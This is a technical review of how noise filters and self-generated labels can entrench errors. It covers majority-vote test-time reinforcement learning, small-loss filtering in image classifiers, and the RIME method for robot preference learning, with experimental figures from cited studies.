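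Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Majority Voting* that majority voting "often induces confirmation bias". *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group) divides the errors into those caused by sampling too few answers and those caused by a model that favours the wrong answer. More votes reduce the first kind but make the second worse. With two possible answers and a model that is right 40% of the time, a vote among five samples picks the wrong answer 68% of the time, and a vote among 65 picks it about 95% of the time. The point of no return in this two-answer case is therefore near 50%, compared with 75% for the dropping filter in the worked example. As with the filter, only outside information can show whether a firm majority is right.

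In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked every problem through majority-vote training with three models. They classed 21.6% of problems as degraded (the model got worse at them) and only 0.7% as newly learned. The models rarely recovered on degraded problems.

Llama-3.2-3B was the weakest of the three models. On the MATH-500 problems it ended up getting wrong, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third, so the model had often been right at first. Under the two-answer theory, a correct majority should have grown stronger, so training on other problems probably caused the decline. Lin and colleagues suggest that pressure from hard problems gradually worsens performance on easier ones.

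Average accuracy did not reveal these losses. Lin and colleagues classed 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems as degraded for Llama, yet its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Accuracy on the other problems must therefore have risen by at least 18 points on average, and by more if the losses were large. Many of the losses were probably partial, even though the paper describes degraded problems as going from correct to incorrect. The share of degraded problems was 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of the problems reliably. The results for small, weak models may therefore exaggerate the risk for much stronger ones, at least on problems that the stronger models mostly get right.

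The finding that almost nothing was newly learned is hard to reconcile with the AMC result, where at least 20 points of accuracy came from problems on which the initial majority answer was wrong. The two studies used different models, and Lin and colleagues may have set a stricter standard for what counts as learning.

### What delays the collapse

The simplest protection is to hold back some problems with checked answers. Shafayat and colleagues did this with 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and used the known solutions to decide when to stop training. At that point, accuracy on other tests was close to its peak. The known solutions show when the model's own labels have stopped being useful, but they don't correct the model.

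Another approach is to update the labels less often, or not at all. Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the original model once, before training, and never updated them. Training became much more stable, with similar accuracy. Because the votes did not change as the model changed, the model could no longer raise its reward by making all its answers the same. But any mistakes in the original labels remain throughout training.

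Zhang and colleagues tried a compromise in which the teacher that supplies the votes is a slowly changing average of the model's past versions. This teacher's pseudo-labels improved steadily during training, while those of a frozen teacher stayed about as accurate as at the start. They also had the model vote on a reworded version of each problem and used the result to label the original. Rewording prevented collapse when they trained on the MATH problem set, but not on a version of DAPO. When Qwen3-4B was trained on DAPO, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, was 64% with plain majority voting, 76% with rewording, 92% with the slowly changing teacher and 85% with known solutions.

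Training on easier problems also helps. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO, it kept improving through three passes. They could choose these problems by how strongly the model's votes agreed, without knowing any solutions. Choosing them this way works only to the extent that the original model's votes agree more strongly when its answer is correct.

Very small datasets seem to avoid collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and He and colleagues report that small datasets remain stable even when every initial majority answer is wrong. This may be because learning stops. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so once all the answers to a problem agree, whether right or wrong, they all receive the average reward and none has any effect.

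Lin and colleagues' remedy uses no outside labels. It tracks how often each problem's majority answer changes, reduces rewards while the answer is unstable, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and skips many updates on problems where a contested answer has since become dominant. The share of degraded problems for Llama fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, and average accuracy across four tests rose from 24.1% to 29.2%. Preserving minority answers delays entrenchment, but the method still cannot determine which answer is correct. He and colleagues found more lasting improvement when the model checked its answers in a task where checking is easier than solving, which provides information that a vote lacks.

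### Where noise filters differ

None of these cases meets the definition of entrenchment. The corrective labels never existed, so no version of the same learner could have used them. A noise filter's mistakes are easier to undo because the corrective labels it discarded already exist, whereas someone repairing a self-trained model has to find new ones.

A filter that drops labels can also do less harm than one that flips them. It can only choose among judgements that annotators made, so it can't relabel every example as 0. If annotators consistently preferred B in some comparison, a dropping filter can at most leave the model without evidence there, while a flipping filter can produce labels that no annotator gave. The confidence loss used in weak-to-strong training, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, likewise mixes the strong model's own predictions with the labels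 it is given.

The evidence on early training applies more directly to reward learning, and it supports training without a filter at first. Including a minimum number of human labels in each batch should help there too, provided the filter cannot remove them. Self-training also confirms that a model can agree more and more with its training labels while its accuracy falls, as in the worked example.

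Some methods are already used in both settings. Wang and colleagues made majority-vote training more cautious by adapting Dr.DPO, a defence against noisy human preferences. Dr.DPO weights each label by the model's current probability for it, raised to the power $1/\beta$, where developers choose $\beta$. In the adapted version, $\beta$ depends on how divided the votes are. The weighting can change which answer wins when human labels disagree, but not in majority-vote training, where all the pseudo-labels for a problem favour the same answer. In the worked example, the model learns in the right direction at $\beta = 1$ and in the wrong direction at $\beta = 0.5$.

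## Small-loss filtering and the clean examples it throws away

Filtering out labels that the model disagrees with makes sense only if there is reason to think the model is right more often than the labels. The best evidence for this comes from experiments on image classifiers, in which networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they learn individual wrong labels.

### Patterns first, wrong labels later

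Networks can memorise almost any set of labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained several standard networks, which reached 99% to 100% accuracy on the random training labels and about 10% on test images, which is chance with ten categories. On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a network learned 95% of the random labels. Training took only a small factor longer than with the true labels. So after enough training, a low loss is no evidence that a label is correct.

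In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied when memorisation happens during training. They randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tracked accuracy on validation images as the networks trained. Validation accuracy peaked while the networks' predictions still differed from many of the training labels, then fell as the networks fitted the remaining labels.

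The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes this order to how the labels' effects on the network combine. Correctly labelled pictures of frogs push the network in similar directions, while random wrong labels push it in different directions and largely cancel out. Most wrong labels therefore keep a high loss for a time, which lets a filter find them. Feature-dependent errors don't cancel out, so a reward model may learn them as early as it learns correct labels.

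The risk of memorisation also depends on how often training repeats each label. Developers commonly train language-model reward models for only one or two passes over the data, which leaves little opportunity for memorisation. A robot's reward model may train on the same few hundred labels many times, so a filter has more memorisation to prevent.

### Early-learning regularisation

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proved that the same two phases occur even in a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points. At first all labels have similar influence, so the correct majority determines what the classifier learns. As the classifier fits the correct labels, their influence shrinks towards zero and the wrong labels' influence grows, until the wrong labels dominate and the classifier memorises them.

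Their remedy keeps every label but adds a term to the loss that holds the model to its earlier predictions. For each example, the method stores a running average $t$ of the probabilities that the model has given to each answer. If $p$ is the list of current probabilities, the loss for that example is

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \ln(1 - p \cdot t)$$

where $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. The product $p \cdot t$ approaches 1 when the model is confident and agrees with its past self, which makes the logarithm very negative and the loss low.

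With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels randomised, the added term raised accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2%. Liu and colleagues also tested a 40% noise rate that depended on the class, and accuracy rose from 80.1% to 90.1%. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, where accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.9%. That dataset contains a million photographs from shopping websites, an estimated 38.5% of them mislabelled.

The method assumes that the model's early predictions are worth preserving. In the worked example, the model wrongly gives A a probability of 0.82, and ordinary training pushes it back with a strength of −0.62. If the running average keeps up with the model's predictions, the new term pushes towards A with a strength of $\lambda(0.82 - 0.5)$, or $0.32\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the total is −0.30, so the model still recovers, but more slowly. At $\lambda = 3$ the total is +0.34 and the mistake grows, as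 it would from any starting probability above 0.65. Below $\lambda = 1.6$ the model recovers from any starting probability. Keeping all the labels therefore doesn't prevent entrenchment if another part of the loss outweighs them.

### What the small-loss theorem proves

Small-loss filters were widely used before anyone had explained mathematically when they should work. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) gave an explanation for classifiers in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*. They assume that every image has one true class and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on that class. Let $T_{ij}$ be the share of images of class $i$ that annotators label $j$. The theorem requires $T_{ii}$ to be larger than every other number in its row and its column. For example, annotators must label dogs "dog" more often than anything else, and must give that label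 to dogs at a higher rate than to any other animal.

A network that minimises the average cross-entropy loss on unlimited noisy data learns the label frequencies, so for an image of class $i$ it gives label $j$ a probability of $T_{ij}$. The loss for that label is $-\ln T_{ij}$. Among images labelled "dog", the network gives that label the highest probability for real dogs, so they have the smallest loss.

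This comparison works only among images with the same label. Suppose annotators label 40% of cats correctly and call the rest dogs or foxes equally often. They label 55% of dogs correctly, call the other 45% wolves, and make no mistakes on wolves or foxes. These numbers satisfy the theorem's conditions, yet a correct "cat" label has a loss of 0.92 and a dog labelled "wolf" has a loss of 0.80. Filtering all the images by a single loss ranking would discard the correctly labelled cats before the mislabelled dogs.

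In theory, preference labels avoid this difficulty because they have only two possible values. If annotators are right more than half the time on every pair, the ideal model gives each correct label a probability above one half and each wrong label a probability below it. Ranking all the labels by loss then separates the correct ones from the wrong ones, even if some pairs are harder than others.

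The remaining condition is that the model in use must be close to the ideal one. Gui and colleagues show that a correct label still has a smaller loss than a wrong one if each of the model's probabilities differs from the ideal by less than half the difference between $T_{ii}$ for the correct label and $T_{ji}$ for the wrong one. With two labels and 20% uniform noise, the limit is (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3. With 40% noise, it is 0.1.

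An early mistake breaks this condition. If the 20% of annotators who chose A in the worked example were wrong, the ideal model would give A a probability of 0.2. The actual model gives it 0.82, an error of 0.62, which is more than twice the limit. Its loss on a correct B label is 1.71. On another pair, where A really is better and the model is ideal, a wrong B label has a loss of 1.61, so the filter would discard the correct label before the wrong one.

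Gui and colleagues acknowledge that after a warm-up period the condition usually holds for only part of the data, and they recommend selecting a small part. This is sensible if the aim is a clean training set, but the labels outside the guarantee include those the model gets most wrong, and a smaller selection leaves out more of them.

They also trained networks on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of a CIFAR-10 training set with 40% uniform noise, to test how much the model's quality matters. Networks trained on more data separated correct and wrong labels more clearly, and a larger share of the labels they selected were correct. A filter is therefore least reliable when the model has seen few labels, which is when a reward model is most likely to be mistaken.

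Another of their experiments gives a rough rate of false rejection. They set each method to keep as many labels as there were correct ones, so for every wrong label a method kept, it rejected a correct one. In one test, they moved 40% of each class's labels to the next class and ran co-teaching, in which two networks choose examples for each other. Of the labels it selected, 81% were correct, so it must have rejected about 19% of the correct labels. Their own method rejected about 15%.

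That method first trains on all the data without a filter, averages each label's loss over the whole run, and then selects once within each class. Selecting within classes made almost no difference under uniform noise, but it raised the share of correct labels in the selection from 92% to 95% when the errors fell only on certain similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Because the method selects only once, after the unfiltered run, the filter's early decisions can't affect later ones. But the average includes losses from early in training, so a correct label that the network learns late can still be mistaken for an error.

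### Which correct labels look wrong

On real data, which labels a network learns late depends heavily on the examples themselves. In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained a simple network for a single pass, starting from 100 different sets of random parameters, and checked its answers on 1,000 examples. On the real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others consistently wrong. A second network with a different starting point would therefore make many of the same early mistakes.

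Feldman and Zhang (2020) argue in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that networks have to memorise unusual examples to learn them. They define an example's memorisation score as the probability that a network predicts the example's label after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. They estimated these scores by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet. About 32% of examples scored at least 0.3.

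A high score means that the rest of the data predicts the label poorly, so the label will usually have a high loss until the network trains on it. Small-loss filters discard examples with high loss. When Feldman and Zhang inspected the images with high scores, they found a mixture of unusual pictures and wrong labels. Removing all the examples with scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random, so the memorised examples contributed more to accuracy than average ones even with the wrong labels included.

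Some of the discarded clean examples were irreplaceable. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, on which accuracy depended strongly on a memorised training image of the same class. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had such an effect. If a filter discards that image, the network has little else to learn the case from. The equivalent in preference data might be the few comparisons that penalise a rare kind of factual error. An earlier theoretical paper by Feldman shows that such examples can be statistically indistinguishable from wrong labels, so a learner must memorise some errors to learn the rare cases.

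Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, measured how filters treat rare classes. They cut the examples of five of the ten MNIST digits to 1% of the usual number, so these digits made up about 1% of the training data, and then added label noise. With 10% noise, the rare digits made up 0.09% of the labels that co-teaching selected. Since the filter keeps about 90% of all labels, it probably rejected around nine tenths of the rare ones. With SIGUA, a method that trains the network away from high-loss labels, the share was even lower, at 0.04%.

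Xia and colleagues point out that a high loss may only mean that the filter has not yet selected enough examples of that kind. Their method subtracts a bonus from each label's average loss, with a larger bonus for labels the filter has rarely selected, so the filter can later select labels it first rejected. If a label's loss then falls quickly, the label was probably correct. The share of rare digits in the selection rose to 0.60%, and test accuracy was nearly 30 points above that of the other filters.

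The same idea would help in the worked example, at least early on. Readmitting one B label moves the model from 0.82 to 0.67, below the point of no return at 0.75, and the filter then keeps the other B labels. A model that has already drifted to 0.96 would need several B labels readmitted.

### Selection that makes the imbalance worse

A filter can create a class imbalance even when the data has none. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained a network on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images in every class, after randomising 60% of the labels. As training went on, a small-loss filter selected more examples from classes the network already handled well and fewer from the others.

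Between passes 100 and 200, the filter also became better at separating correct from wrong labels in the well-represented classes and worse in the poorly represented ones. Wei and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop in which the filter discards more examples from classes with high losses, so the network improves little on those classes and their losses stay high at the next selection. This is the same process as in the worked example, but it affects whole classes.

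They also compared co-teaching with ordinary training on the same noisy data. In the table, an imbalance of 100 means the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. The last two datasets require fine distinctions, one between dog breeds and the other between bird species.

| Dataset | Randomised labels | Accuracy without a filter | Accuracy with co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 20% | 85.0% | 87.2% |
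| CIFAR-10, balanced | 40% | 79.6% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10, imbalance of 10 | 20% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, imbalance of 10 | 40% | 70.1% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10, imbalance of 100 | 20% | 62.2% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, imbalance of 100 | 40% | 48.1% | 30.8% |
| Stanford Dogs | 40% | 51.4% | 49.2% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 40% | 64.0% | 46.6% |

The filter improved performance on balanced data but greatly reduced it when imbalance and noise were both high. This large drop did not occur on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-100, where the two approaches were within three points of each other, usually with the filter slightly behind.

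This comes close to the test for entrenchment, because the unfiltered learner did better with the same labels. It isn't conclusive, because the figures are averages over all classes and don't show which mistakes the networks made early on, and because co-teaching differs from a network that filters its own data. But together with the measurements of which labels filters reject, the figures make entrenchment the most likely explanation for much of the loss.

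Several remedies readmit or favour the labels that a filter neglects. *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) alternates between periods of excluding high-loss labels and periods of readmitting them with reduced weight. With one of its weighting formulas, a B label in the worked example would have about 65% of its normal influence. A single B label would still move the model from 0.82 to 0.73, just below the point of no return.

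Wei and colleagues instead draw training examples more often from classes the filter has left with too few. Without this step, their method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise fell from 92.8% to 88.8%. Both this step and selecting within classes are harder to apply to reward learning, because preference data has no ready-made classes. Developers could group pairs by topic or length, but that would protect a rare type of comparison only if they had thought of it in advance.

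### Whether the average gain is worth the loss

Defenders of filtering can reply that wrong labels harm the model everywhere, while rare cases are few. With 50% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, Gui and colleagues' filter raised their network's final accuracy from 55.2% to 87.9%. The reply also gets some support from Feldman and Zhang's figures, since removing nearly a third of ImageNet, including its most unusual examples, lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points.

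Stopping training at the right time would have achieved most of that 33-point gain without a filter. The unfiltered network had reached 84.9% earlier in training, when its validation accuracy peaked, compared with 88.2% for the filtered one. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, is another option. Arpit and colleagues found that it limited the memorisation of random labels with little effect on accuracy on real data. Neither technique singles out the labels that contradict the model, but both can leave unusual examples unlearned. Early stopping also requires validation data good enough to show when to stop.

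The reply also depends on how developers calculate the average. Suppose a reward model starts at 80% accuracy on every type of pair, and a filter raises this to 83% on 99% of pairs but lowers it to 20% on the remaining 1%, which are all of one rare type. Average accuracy rises by 2.4 points, even though the model now ranks most pairs of the rare type backwards. The damage in the CIFAR-10 experiments was visible because the test set weighted rare and common classes equally. A test set with the same proportions as the training data would have hidden most of it.

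That trade may be reasonable for a classifier that will see the same mix of images after training. It is riskier for a reward model, because training a chatbot against it can make a rare kind of overrated answer common. The harm then depends on how much the reward model overrates the answer and how easily the chatbot can produce it, and much less on how often the answer appeared in the original data.

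## RIME: a robot learner that drops and flips human preferences

Image classifiers can learn common patterns from tens of thousands of labelled pictures before filtering starts. A robot that learns from human preferences may get only 500 labels in total, 50 at a time, while its behaviour keeps changing. RIME (Cheng et al., 2024) uses small-loss selection under these conditions. It also flips the labels to which its reward model gives the lowest probabilities, so it combines dropping and flipping, the two treatments that can reverse learning in the worked example.

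RIME builds on *PEBBLE* (2021), which does not filter labels. The robot first explores without any labels, earning a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so that people later have varied behaviour to compare. In each round of training that follows, the learner chooses pairs of clips, a person labels them, the reward model trains on the labels, and the robot practises using the new scores. After each round, PEBBLE also rescores everything the robot has done so far, so errors and corrections in the reward model soon affect all of the robot's stored experience, and they spread equally fast.

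Small errors in the reward can become large errors in behaviour, because a robot chooses actions by estimating its total future reward. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the reward model is off by $\delta$ per step on average, these estimates can be off by up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. They set $\gamma$ to 0.99, which makes the limit $100\delta$.

### How RIME treats each label

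RIME uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure the mismatch between a label and the reward model's prediction. For a label that names one clip as better, this equals the cross-entropy loss. RIME trains on labels with a loss below a lower threshold unchanged, flips those above an upper threshold before training on them, and drops those in between. It stores the dropped labels, so they can return in a later round if the model's prediction has changed.

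The upper threshold is fixed at $3\ln 10$, or about 6.9, so RIME flips a label if the model gives it less than one chance in a thousand. The threshold is strict, but robot reward models easily become that confident. A clip lasts 50 steps, and the model scores each step between −1 and 1. If one clip scores 0.14 more per step than another, the total gap exceeds 6.9, and the model gives the higher-scoring clip a probability of 99.9%.

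The lower threshold changes during training:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta_t\, s$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels that RIME used in the previous round, $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and $\beta_t$ is a tolerance that shrinks over time. Without the tolerance, if the least probable label used in the previous round had a probability of 74%, RIME would now drop labels with a probability below about 26%.

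The tolerance exists because the robot keeps producing new behaviour, on which even correct labels may have a high loss. Its weight $\beta_t$ starts at 3 and falls steadily to 1. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, this takes about a third of the reward model's training. Suppose $\rho$ and $s$ are both 0.3. When $\beta_t$ is 3, the threshold is 2.25, and RIME drops only labels with a probability below 11%. By the time $\beta_t$ reaches 1, the threshold has fallen to 1.65 and the cutoff has risen to 19%. In the worked example, the model wrongly gives A a probability of 82%, so the correct label, B, has a probability of 18%. RIME would therefore use that label early in training and drop it later.

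RIME initially sets $\rho$ to infinity, which removes the lower threshold. The first round of training therefore uses every label and may bring a mistaken model back to where it can still recover.

However, the thresholds end up strict. With 30% of labels wrong, the lower threshold settled at 0.972 (a probability of 38%) on Walker and 0.711 (49%) on Button Press, a task in which a simulated arm presses a button. By the end of training on Button Press, RIME was dropping nearly every label that contradicted the model's ranking. If the model was wrong about some kind of clip by then, almost no label could correct it.

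### What the theorem assumes

Cheng and colleagues derive the first two terms of the threshold from a theorem. It assumes that the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$, and concludes that the loss on every wrong label is at least

$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

For labels that name a winner, the proof relies only on the two probabilities adding up to 1. If every correct label has a probability of at least 90%, every wrong label has at most 10%, so a threshold between 10% and 90% separates correct labels from wrong ones perfectly.

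With the early mistake included, the correct B label has a loss of 1.71, so $\rho$ must be at least 1.71. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that wrong labels have a loss of at least 0.2. A threshold of 0.2 would drop every label the model gives a probability below 82%, including the B label and many other correct ones. The theorem can separate correct labels from wrong ones only if $\rho$ is below $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The model then already ranks every correctly labelled pair correctly, so the theorem doesn't show that the filter is safe while correct labels still have mistakes to fix.

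RIME cannot compute the true $\rho$, because its data does not show which labels are correct. It instead uses the largest loss among the labels it accepted or flipped, computing the loss for flipped labels after the flip. If it has rejected the B labels, the calculation omits their loss of 1.71, and the assumption can appear to hold when it does not.

The way RIME estimates $\rho$ offers some protection. If the comparison between A and B were the whole dataset, the accepted A labels would have a probability of 82%. The cutoff would then be 18%, which is also the probability of the B labels, so the tolerance would let them back in. This would be true however confident the model became. In a larger dataset, though, RIME will usually have accepted some less probable label, perhaps on a pair of nearly equal clips, and this raises the cutoff above 18%. A mistake may then become entrenched if the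 model is more confident about it than about the least certain label RIME has accepted.

### A warm start without human preferences

Cheng and colleagues recognised that a filter's mistakes can accumulate, so RIME uses a warm start, in which the reward model begins training before the first human label arrives. *TREND* (2025) cites the same risk as the reason for having three reward models choose labels for one another.

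During the robot's initial exploration, the reward model learns to predict the bonus for unfamiliar states. This bonus is the logarithm of the distance between a state and one of its nearest neighbours among the states the robot has already visited. When labelling begins, the reward model therefore gives high scores to unusual behaviour, without any human preference having gone into them. These scores may be a reasonable starting point for a robot that has to get off the floor and move, but a poor one for a task such as standing still.

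The scores can also be extreme. RIME divides the bonus by three times its standard deviation, so a difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.33 points per step. If one clip is on average 0.41 standard deviations more novel than another, the gap over 50 steps is about 6.9 points. A reward model that had learned the bonus accurately would assign a 99.9% probability to the more novel clip being preferred, and RIME would flip the label of a person who preferred the other clip.

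This should do little harm in the first round. With no lower threshold, the published algorithm trains on such a label twice, once as given and once flipped. The original contradicts the model and has nearly full influence, while the flipped copy has about a thousandth as much. The danger comes later, with kinds of behaviour that the first labels did not cover and where the model may still favour novelty.

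The way RIME chooses its questions could make this worse. Its reward model is a group of three networks, and the learner asks people about the pairs on which the three disagree most. All three have just learned the same novelty bonus, so they may make the same mistakes because of it. The learner would then seldom ask about the pairs they misjudge. Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

The warm start also has a purpose unrelated to filtering. PEBBLE discards the robot's estimates of future reward when labelling begins, because they are based on the exploration bonus and the reward model is not. RIME's warm start makes the reward model match the bonus, so the robot can keep its estimates and loses less of what it learned while exploring. A better score with the warm start therefore doesn't prove that the filter made fewer mistakes.

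### Which parts of RIME helped

Cheng and colleagues removed each part in turn to see what it contributed, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows two of the settings, Walker and Button Press. The Walker score is the return, which can reach 1,000, and the Button Press score is the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Version | Walker, 10% of labels wrong | Button Press, 30% of labels wrong |
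|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, no protection | 749 | 22% |
| Filter and flipping, no warm start | 688 | 65% |
| Warm start and flipping, no filter | 886 | 35% |
| Full RIME | 909 | 80% |

On Walker, filtering and flipping without a warm start scored 61 points lower than PEBBLE, which has no protection. Accumulated selection errors would produce this pattern, but PEBBLE's score had a standard deviation of 123 across runs, so the difference could easily be chance. On Button Press, the same combination tripled the success rate. Button Press had 20,000 labels and Walker had 500, which fits the finding from image classifiers that filters are least reliable when the model has seen few labels.

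With the warm start in place, adding the lower threshold raised Walker's score from 886 to 909 at 10% noise, well within the variation between runs. At 30% noise, it raised the score from 492 to 741. The relative gain on Button Press was even larger, although the full method's success rate had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Dropping labels helps on average when many of them are wrong at random.

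Some of RIME's advantage is unrelated to label noise. With perfect labels on Walker, it scored 959 and PEBBLE scored 877. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, RIME had no advantage, averaging 602 over five noise rates compared with PEBBLE's 605.

Cheng and colleagues also tried other defences on PEBBLE, without a warm start and with 30% of labels wrong. Using mean absolute error as the loss, which slows learning but does not reverse it in the worked example, raised the success rate on Button Press to 71%. Dropping a growing share of the labels with the highest loss, up to 30%, raised it to 74%. Both rates are slightly higher than RIME's filter and flipping achieved without the warm start, though the spreads overlap heavily. On Walker, mean absolute error scored 453, hardly better than PEBBLE's 431, and dropping labels scored 572.

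### Filters that were too strict

The best evidence that rejecting labels can do harm comes from a test Cheng and colleagues ran for another purpose. Using Walker with 30% of labels wrong, they replaced the lower threshold with fixed values to see whether it needed to change during training.

| Lower threshold | Drops labels with a probability below | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 492 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 98 |
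| 0.7 | 50% | 179 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 256 |
| 1.1 | 33% | 468 |
| 1.3 | 27% | 325 |
| Changing (RIME) | 38% by the end | 741 |

A threshold of 0.5 drops even the labels on pairs the model is undecided about, and the robot learned much less with it than with no threshold. This strict filter also removed many wrong labels, so the damage most likely came from the correct ones it rejected. RIME's own threshold ended between 0.9 and 1.1, yet fixed thresholds at those two values gave far lower scores, so starting with a lenient threshold evidently matters. Cheng and colleagues likewise attribute the poor results to incorrect selections that lead to further errors.

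This comes close to demonstrating entrenchment, but an average return cannot show which mistakes persisted. A filter that rejects most labels may instead leave the reward model with too little to learn from. On Button Press, the success rate was 37% with the strictest threshold, about the same as with no threshold, and between 49% and 65% with the other thresholds.

Another result weakly supports the same conclusion. If errors are random, more labels should help an unfiltered learner a good deal. When Cheng and colleagues gave RIME ten times as many labels, with 40% of them wrong, its return on Walker rose only from 498 to 555. The filter could cause this by rejecting the labels that would have corrected the model. However, the same increase in labels raised the return on HalfCheetah from 247 to 393, and they did not give PEBBLE ten times as many labels for comparison.

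Flipping labels raised RIME's average score in the ablation. On Walker, however, RIME did better when it flipped only labels with a probability below one in 10,000, a tenth of the usual cutoff.

### Five students and a backflip

The test with real people used a one-legged robot called Hopper. The five students whose labels contradicted the experts' reward function nearly 40% of the time each taught two robots, one running RIME and the other PEBBLE. Cheng and colleagues mixed the clips so that the students could not tell which learner they were labelling for. Each learner received 100 labels in rounds of 10, which took about five minutes of labelling. RIME did significantly better than PEBBLE and learned to do several backflips in a row.

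The result is encouraging for such a small study, and the errors were at least real. The reward model still learned something people would recognise as a backflip, even with about 40% of the labels counted as wrong. But the study covered only one task and five annotators, and the comparison included the warm start.

The 40% also depends on treating the experts' formula as the truth. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined two existing sets of human labels for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen, and found that 60% of the labels in one set and 55% in the other contradicted the task's reward function. Guessing would produce only 50% disagreement, so the annotators were probably judging something that the reward function did not measure, or measured differently. If so, a filter that dropped their surprising labels might be discarding a consistent human preference.

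### Errors that follow a pattern

Cheng and colleagues chose most of their simulated errors at random. In January 2026, Li and colleagues tested RIME with errors that depended on what the clips showed. They used three walking and running robots and three robot-arm tasks, with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong.

Their noise types correspond to different ways in which an annotator might fail:

- **Similarity noise** falls on clips that are hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues measured similarity both directly and with a neural network that compresses each clip into a short description.
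- **Magnitude noise** depends on how forcefully the robot moves, since jerky movements may look unstable whether or not they are effective.
- **Margin noise** reverses the labels on pairs to which the learner's own reward model gives the closest scores.
- **Hybrid noise** combines margin noise with one of the others.
- **Adversarial noise** reverses labels where the wrong answer best matches the reward model's current prediction. It confirms the model's mistakes, and no real annotator could produce it deliberately without knowing both the model's scores and the right answers.

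There are eight types if the variants are counted separately. For the walking and running robots at 10% noise, RIME's average return was lower than with uniform noise in 20 of 24 comparisons, or 83%. The share was 46% at 20% noise, 75% at 30%, and 67% at 40%.

These counts treat every difference as a loss, however small. On Quadruped, a four-legged robot, 10% magnitude noise counts as harder than uniform noise because RIME's return fell from 575 to 568, although the standard deviation with uniform noise was 270. The larger losses are more informative. On Hammer, one of the robot-arm tasks, RIME's return fell from 4,058 with 10% uniform noise to 1,378 with 10% similarity noise. PEBBLE, which has no filter, fell only from 2,478 to 2,002, so it was well behind RIME under random errors but ahead under patterned ones.

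RIME failed most completely on HalfCheetah with 40% of labels wrong. The table compares RIME with PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, none of which filters labels. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced RUNE, which rewards the robot for behaviour that several reward models disagree about. SURF adds pseudo-labels that its reward model is confident about.

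| Noise type | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Similarity, direct | 270 | 231 | 206 | 93 |
| Similarity, compressed | 212 | 239 | 323 | 75 |
| Magnitude | 114 | 135 | 123 | 136 |
| Margin | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Margin and direct similarity | 0.04 | 280 | 240 | 73 |
| Margin and compressed similarity | 251 | 344 | 156 | 119 |
| Margin and magnitude | 79 | 56 | 119 | 96 |

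With margin noise, alone or combined with direct similarity, RIME's robot barely learned to run, while the other three learners made some progress. Standard deviations of 100 or more are common in this table, so most of the smaller differences mean little, but this caveat doesn't apply to RIME's two failures. In the combined case, its standard deviation was 0.08, which means that all five runs failed.

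RUNE was the most stable of the four. SURF was often the weakest, and Li and colleagues suggest that its pseudo-labels amplify the annotators' errors. *SURF* (2022) warns that inaccurate pseudo-labels can seriously harm learning, so it uses only confident ones. This filter offers little protection when the model has learned the wrong ranking from the labels.

### How RIME compares with PEBBLE overall

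Li and colleagues conclude that learners without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. They base this on how often RIME failed to come first among the four learners, which was in 63% of cases on Walker, 56% on Quadruped and 94% on HalfCheetah. But four equally good learners would each fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME came first more often than that baseline implies on Walker and Quadruped.

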